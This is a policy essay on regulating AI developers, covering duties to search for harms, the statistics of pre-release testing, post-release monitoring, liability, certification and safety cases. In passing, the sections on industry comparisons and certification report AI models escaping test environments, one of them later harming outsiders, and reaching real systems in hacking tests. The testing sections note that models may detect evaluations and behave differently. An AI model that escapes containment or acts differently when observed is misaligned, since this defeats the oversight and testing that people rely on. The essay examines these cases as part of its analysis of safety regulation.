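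The opinion binds only the commission, and it is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*). Private claims and claims under state law survive (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). But the commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). These are apparently the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they can expect little federal help in finding a fairer model.

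### A duty to know

Lange says developers of AI assistants owe their users a duty of care. That duty leads to a much broader one, a duty to know. A user may drift into delusion over months of conversations, none of which looks alarming alone, while the developer could see the pattern across many users. If the developer could detect such a pattern and doesn't, it breaches its duty by not knowing, even if nothing could have prevented the harm.

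American corporate law has a limited version of this idea. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, to sue its directors after a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. But directors owe this duty to the company, not its customers, and they can meet it by making a good-faith effort to set up a monitoring system, even if the system is mediocre.

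Lange limits the duty to know to what is reasonable, since a duty to know everything one could know would never end. Because people will disagree about what is reasonable, Lange proposes that reviewers with no commercial tie to the developer examine its training data, monitoring systems and cost estimates. They could publish what they found. A developer that said monitoring was too expensive but never let such reviewers check would not have met the standard.

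This would expose a developer that exaggerates its costs, but the reviewers would still have to decide how much cost is too much. Lange asks them to judge by users' interests, but users want privacy and affordable products as well as safety. Reviewers who pay for none of the monitoring may also demand too much of it. They could at least ask what the developer found in recent rounds of searching and what another round would probably add, as in the calculation with the $10,000 tests. Someone would also have to pay the reviewers, perhaps from a central fund like the one in Gujarat.

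### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Testing before release can rule out common failures but not rare ones. If a model fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests find no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with finding no failures, at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3.

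After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures over 100 million conversations. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. The developer would need 3 million clean tests to reduce the limit to 100 failures, and 300 million, three times the number of conversations, to reduce it to one.

Even these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A developer learns much less from 10,000 rewordings of the same question than from 10,000 different questions, and a model that detects when it is being tested may behave differently in real use. Testers who deliberately try to provoke failures can find them faster, but their results don't show how often failures will happen in ordinary use.

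A developer can learn much more after release. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but it would happen about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations. The developer still has to notice it. If an automated monitor catches 80% of these failures and flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations, it will produce about 800 correct warnings and 100,000 false ones, so the developer needs a second, more careful check.

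A law can reduce the harm done in the meantime by requiring a gradual release. If only 1% of the 100 million conversations take place before the first review, the worst case is 300 failures instead of 30,000. Gradual release is not enough when a single failure could be catastrophic, so for those dangers developers also need targeted tests before release and safeguards that still work if the tests missed something.

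### Reading what users write

Monitoring after release usually means that a person or a program reads users' conversations, which may be about their illnesses, debts or marriages. Lange acknowledges that a duty to know gives the developer more power over its users. EU data protection law also requires companies to use only the personal data they need for their purpose. Developers can partly avoid the conflict between monitoring and privacy by studying patterns across conversations rather than individual users. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, uses a model to summarise conversations and group the summaries, and leaves out groups too small to protect users' identities.

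A developer could also design its product so that the company cannot see harmful patterns, and cite privacy as the reason. Lange would let a developer limit what it sees to protect users, but not to avoid learning what it has a duty to know. Lange relies on documents to tell these motives apart, but a company can easily write down a good reason that wasn't its real one. It may be more useful to ask whether the developer used the less intrusive methods it still had, such as simulated conversations and surveys of volunteers.

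Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars European governments from placing a general obligation on intermediaries, such as social networks and hosting companies, to monitor what users store or send, or to actively look for illegal activity. This ban is compatible with the Act's yearly risk assessments because a platform can study how its algorithm spreads illegal posts without checking every post. It is less clear how far the ban covers a chatbot, which writes its own answers instead of just storing what users post.

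American law has a similar limit even for child sexual abuse material. An online provider that learns of such material on its service must report it to a national centre, and risks a fine if it doesn't. The law expressly does not require providers to search for the material, though many large ones do so voluntarily.

One reason for this limit is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally apply to a private company, but if the law forced a company to search its users' messages, a court could treat the company as an agent of the government. A judge might then exclude the evidence because nobody had obtained a warrant, and an offender could go free. A court could also uphold the searches. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that drug tests carried out by private railways under federal rules were government searches, but found them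 reasonable.

The problem does not arise when a developer tests its own model before release, because testing does not involve searching anyone's messages. But requiring the developer to write about the results can raise a free speech problem under the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required online businesses to report how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court thought the state was probably forcing companies to express opinions. A duty to report whether a model can write working malware should be easier to defend, because the developer would be reporting a test result rather than an opinion.

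### When the test is a crime

Some safety tests are illegal. To check directly whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material, a tester has to try to make some, and in many countries that is a crime whatever the motive. Developers can remove known abuse images from the training data, but the model may still be able to create new ones.

In November 2025 the British government announced an exception, in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this ability under strict conditions. The tests would be voluntary, although the children's charity NSPCC wanted them to be compulsory.

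Outside researchers face other obstacles. Some asked the US Copyright Office for an exception that would let them bypass a model's technical protections to study bias and other harmful output. The office recommended against it in 2024 because it found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from copyright law. A developer can still close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of service.

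Much of the information needed to test a model for nuclear weapons risks is secret. The EU's Code of Practice still requires its signatories to assess whether their models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose specialists can lawfully use classified knowledge to judge a model's answers. A smaller developer, or one outside the United States, may have no government agency willing to help in this way.

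## Does the evidence from other industries apply to AI developers?

Most of the evidence on search duties comes from chicken plants, factories and ordinary workplaces. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the kind of rule that suits an industry depends on how much it costs a regulator to measure the harm each firm does, and on how much firms differ from one another or change over time.

| | Harm is cheap to measure | Harm is expensive to measure |
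|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike and change slowly | Performance standard or technology standard | Technology standard |
| Firms differ or change quickly | Performance standard | Management-based regulation |

A regulator that can measure the harm can set a limit and let firms decide how to meet it. If it can't measure the harm, but every firm uses much the same process, it can study that process once and prescribe the equipment. When it can do neither, there is a case for making the firm do the analysis.

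Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI in the bottom right-hand cell because AI systems differ in design, training and use, and change quickly. In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), they describe a restaurant that uses a general-purpose model to take orders. If the restaurant also lets the model answer questions about allergies, a wrong answer could kill someone, and a test designed for taking orders would not reveal the danger. They would still allow specific rules for hazards that regulators understand well. For example, a rule might require a chatbot to give crisis line details to anyone who asks how to harm themselves.

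Hiring tools fit this cell less well, because anyone with a vendor's records and data on race can easily calculate selection rates. Requiring a minimum ratio between racial groups' selection rates for each position could therefore work, if the vendor were allowed to justify a low ratio.

The companies that train the most capable models also have more in common than the argument suggests. Anthropic and the UK's AISI both ran hacking tests in which models reached real systems over a live internet connection. Requiring testers to confirm that the connection was off would probably have prevented those incidents, though not OpenAI's, in which the models found their own way out of the test environment.

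Even where the conditions hold and the other types of rule would work badly, management-based regulation might not work well either. Coglianese and Crum cite the falls in pollution under state planning laws and in illness under the juice rule, but these are among the most favourable results available. The results from raw chicken and California's workplaces were weaker. The theory also has a difficulty, because when harm is hard to measure, the regulator has more reason to leave the search to the firm but more trouble telling whether the firm really searched.

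### A chicken plant and an AI developer

Chicken plant operators know they have to control salmonella, whereas AI developers have to look for hazards that perhaps nobody has described yet. Coglianese and Crum mention a database of more than 1,000 AI risks, but a developer can't tell from a long list which combination of circumstances will cause harm. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute expresses doubt that developers have the expertise to recognise every kind of harm. It cites people who suffered mental or physical harm after using chatbots in ways developers had not anticipated, including long conversations that made a model's safety training less effective. A duty to search for unfamiliar hazards is therefore less likely to work for AI than for food.

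AI developers have one advantage, which is that they can search records of what their models did, whereas a plant cannot test the chicken it sold last April. Anthropic reread its models' records from that month and found the break-ins within a day. A search duty for AI should therefore require developers to keep such records, so that when one company discovers a new hazard, the others can check whether they have already had the same problem.

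Test results for AI models should be easier to verify than measurements in other industries, but they can be harder to interpret. In Gujarat, engineers had to return to a factory within weeks because its pollution changed. An exact copy of a model doesn't change, so an inspector with access to it can repeat a developer's tests months later. That should make invented results easier to catch. Repeating a test would help less with interpreting the result when the model may have recognised the test. AISI and Anthropic still disagree about what such results mean.

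AI products also change much faster than a plant's chiller. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reports that developers update their models almost weekly. If an outside evaluation takes six weeks, the developer may have released five or six updates before the evaluators finish. A yearly search would be too infrequent, so developers could instead run automated tests on every update and repeat the full search after any significant change. Ball proposes regulating the company rather than each model, which would also cover internal testing and research practices.

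However, repeated searches could be more useful for AI developers because their models change quickly. Massachusetts factories found fewer new ideas each time they rewrote their plans because their processes stayed much the same. A developer that releases a more capable model every few months is unlikely to run out of new hazards to find.

The best reason to expect a search duty to work better for leading AI developers than for most industries is that there are so few of them. California could inspect a typical workplace only once every 70 to 90 years. If ten companies train models that pose systemic risk, the AI Office's 38-person safety team has nearly four people for each company. These companies can also afford thorough searches. But they can pay experts far more than a regulator can, and with so few companies, researchers may never find a good comparison group to show whether the duty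 works. Employers that use hiring tools are far more numerous, so inspecting them would be more like inspecting California's workplaces.

The inspectors are new to the work. Coglianese and Crum think AI regulators will need more money and talent than most. Ball warns that they may not get enough, noting that Congress has underfunded the American agency that controls AI chip exports even though both parties support the controls. New York City's first attempt to enforce its hiring law also went badly. These problems make a search duty less likely to work in its early years, but experienced inspectors can fail too, as the deaths from Boar's Head liverwurst showed.

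### Would liability be enough?

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argued against the detailed advance duties in the draft AI Act. It proposed banning a few unacceptable uses and otherwise relying mainly on liability, because legislators cannot predict what people will do with a general-purpose technology but can make companies responsible for correcting unlawful results. A company that expects this has a reason to record what data it used and to know how to retrain its model.

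The proposal divides responsibility according to the cause of the harm and how often the system changes. Suppose a car park uses software to read number plates. If the country introduces a new style of plate, the developer should be liable for updating the software. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park operator would be responsible for the resulting loss. For a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, the developer and the company offering it would share liability for attempts to corrupt its data. A developer could not use a contract to transfer its duty to correct unlawful results to its customers.

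This would work well for harms that people notice. Someone who finds that a chatbot has invented a criminal record for them can complain, and the companies would have to correct it quickly. But it would do little about a gap in selection rates that no applicant can see. Coglianese and Crum add that a claimant may struggle to show whether the developer, the data supplier, the deployer or the user caused the harm. Liability is also less effective when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most 5%.

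Kretschmer and colleagues also want regulation to concentrate on data. This is attractive because a developer has more control over its data than over what users do with the finished product. Amazon, for example, abandoned an experimental hiring tool that favoured men. Coglianese and Crum trace the bias to training data in which men were heavily overrepresented. Amazon might have predicted the problem by checking the data.

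But clean data does not guarantee a fair model. A model trained without any record of race can still discriminate by postcode, and gaps may appear only among real applicants, as they did at pymetrics. Kretschmer and colleagues themselves criticised the draft Act's demand for data "free of errors and complete" as unrealistic, and pointed out that data goes out of date. A data inspection probably would not have revealed Anthropic's open internet connection. Checking data is best treated as one part of a search for harms.

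### Should private bodies certify developers?

Ball wants government to license several private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers annually. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that earned a certificate would be protected from private claims for harm caused by people who misuse their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

The case for private oversight rests on more than a general preference for private business. Ball argues that a single government regulator would attract lobbying both from AI companies and from professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine. Competing private organisations could hire faster, try different methods and use AI in their own audits. Ball also considers lawsuits a poor substitute. By Ball's account, victims receive only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases, compared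 with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury scheme. Claimants also have reason to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame.

Ball would keep developers liable when their own model escapes from a test and harms outsiders. In 2025 this was a hypothetical example, but a year later it happened at OpenAI.

Evidence from other industries helps to identify two weaknesses in the scheme. Developers would choose their certifier, much as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from all its clients and so give careful companies a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But if one certifier covered half the industry, officials might hesitate to punish every client for one company's failure. It would be safer for government to assign, pay and check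 the certifiers, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat.

The other weakness is that the reward for joining, protection from lawsuits, is valuable only to a company that expects to be sued. Voluntary certification might attract developers worried about a public disaster, but it would offer little to a company whose victims don't know they have been harmed. Ball's scheme would also exclude discrimination claims unless legislators chose to add them.

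### Can small companies afford to search?

Colorado's governor thought the state's original AI law was too complex, and Ball cites it as an example of rules that add paperwork without specifying what responsible use requires. The cost of such rules can also protect large companies from competition. If an assessment costs $200,000 regardless of firm size, that is 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $2 million and 0.02% for one that earns $1 billion.

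That is a good reason to exempt small developers from duties meant for the most capable models, as California does with its revenue threshold. A threshold based on computing power alone is less reliable because, as Ball points out, smaller companies may be able to afford in a few years the amount that only the leading companies can afford today.

Exempting small hiring vendors is harder to justify, because a vendor with 20 employees can screen hundreds of thousands of applicants. Regulators could instead reduce the cost of testing, for example by providing standard software for calculating selection rates. A vendor could also test its model once and share the results with all its customers, who would then only need to check what differs in their own use.

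Replacing search duties with liability would not necessarily help small companies either. Kretschmer and colleagues acknowledge that heavy liability for developers may favour large firms, which can bear the legal risk more easily. A small company that avoids a $200,000 search may also leave the people it harms with much larger losses.

### Making developers prove that a model is safe

Some researchers think a duty to search is too weak, because a developer could search carefully, learn nothing conclusive and release the model anyway. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose putting the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator would set a maximum acceptable probability for each type of catastrophe, and the developer would have to show that its work stayed below those limits. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled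 biological weapons and 1 in 10,000 for a widespread, significant increase in discrimination.

The approach comes from industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that serious damage to the core is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this partly from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. They can also roughly check the estimate against experience, because 400 reactors that only just met the standard would together have about one such accident every 25 years.

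An AI developer has much less evidence to work from. It can test how often a model gives useful advice about a pathogen, but the chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out and whether they can get the materials. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest combining several kinds of evidence: how the model behaves, what happens inside it, how the developer trained it, and how well the company handles security and emergencies. They acknowledged in 2024 that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. Anthropic has since used methods from this research to look for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested, which helps in judging test results but is far from proof that a model is safe.

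If nobody can produce the proof, the requirement becomes a ban. Supporters can reply that a company should not release a product unless it can show that the product is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That is persuasive for the most extreme dangers but less so for ordinary harms, where a delay also deprives people of a useful product and the existing human process may be worse than the product.

### Safety cases on oil platforms and aircraft

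Developers would probably present their proof as a safety case. *DesCert* (2022) quotes the usual British definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Test results alone are not enough, because a safety case must also explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. AISI has worked on AI safety cases built around what the Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls "inability arguments", which try to show that a model lacks the ability to cause large-scale harm. A developer whose model has already broken into real companies would struggle to make that argument about hacking.

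Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil after 167 people died in the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988. Workers on the North Sea platform had started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Under rules introduced in 1992, the operator of each installation had to show how it would control major hazards in a safety case submitted to the Health and Safety Executive, which had to accept it before the installation could operate.

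No offshore disaster on that scale has happened in British waters since, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. Even if such disasters happened once every 30 years on average without safety cases, there would be about a three in ten chance of having none since 1992. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) reports that Sujan and Habli found no conclusive evidence that safety assurance works in any industry. Good statistics on its effects are hard to get, and industries prepare their safety cases so differently that researchers can't easily tell which part made a difference.

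The clearest evidence of failure comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser. The official review, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

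According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they then used the paperwork to confirm what they already believed. *DesCert* argues that the safety case also distracted them from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from anything that could ignite it outside the engine's combustion chamber. The review concluded that the accident would not have happened if they had done the work properly.

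An AI developer could easily make the same mistake, because a model that has caused no disaster in a year of use can seem safe even if it isn't. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, that surviving a danger once doesn't guarantee surviving it again.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod review, said in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that the military system had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The safety cases were long and obscure, their writers took too little account of the people who operated the aircraft, and auditors checked only whether everyone had followed the process. The review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations, according to a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, and set up the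 Military Aviation Authority to regulate safety.

A regulator that requires safety cases for AI could guard against this by appointing and paying its own reviewers to look for the weakest step in the argument. QinetiQ's role shows that calling an adviser independent is not enough. The reviewers would need access to the model and to the staff who tested it, and the regulator would need the power to refuse a release if the developer could not answer their objections.
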